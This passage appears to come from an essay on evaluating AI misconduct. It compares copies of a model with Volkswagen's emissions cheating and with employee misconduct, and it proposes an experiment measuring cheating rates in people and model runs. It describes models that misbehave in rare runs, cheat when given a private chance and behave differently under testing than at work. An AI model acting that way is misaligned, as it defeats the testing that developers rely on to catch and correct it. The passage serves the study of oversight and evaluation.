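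The effects of running copies of a model fall somewhere between those of the copying at Volkswagen and those of parallel misconduct by employees. Volkswagen's software did the same thing in every car, while copies of a model share a disposition that may affect their behavior only under some prompts and in some runs. A test of two cars exposed Volkswagen, but two runs would probably not expose a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs. But a developer can run the test 1,000 times and would then almost certainly see the misconduct, whereas nobody can test an employee that often without the employee noticing. The developer loses this advantage if the model behaves differently in tests than at work.

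A direct comparison would be fairly simple to start. Researchers could give several hundred employees and several hundred runs of one model the same task, reward and private opportunity to cheat, then repeat the experiment with different rewards and wording. The variation in cheating rates between conditions would give a value of r for each group. Repeating the test with the same people and with fresh runs of the model would also show whether refusals to cheat last.
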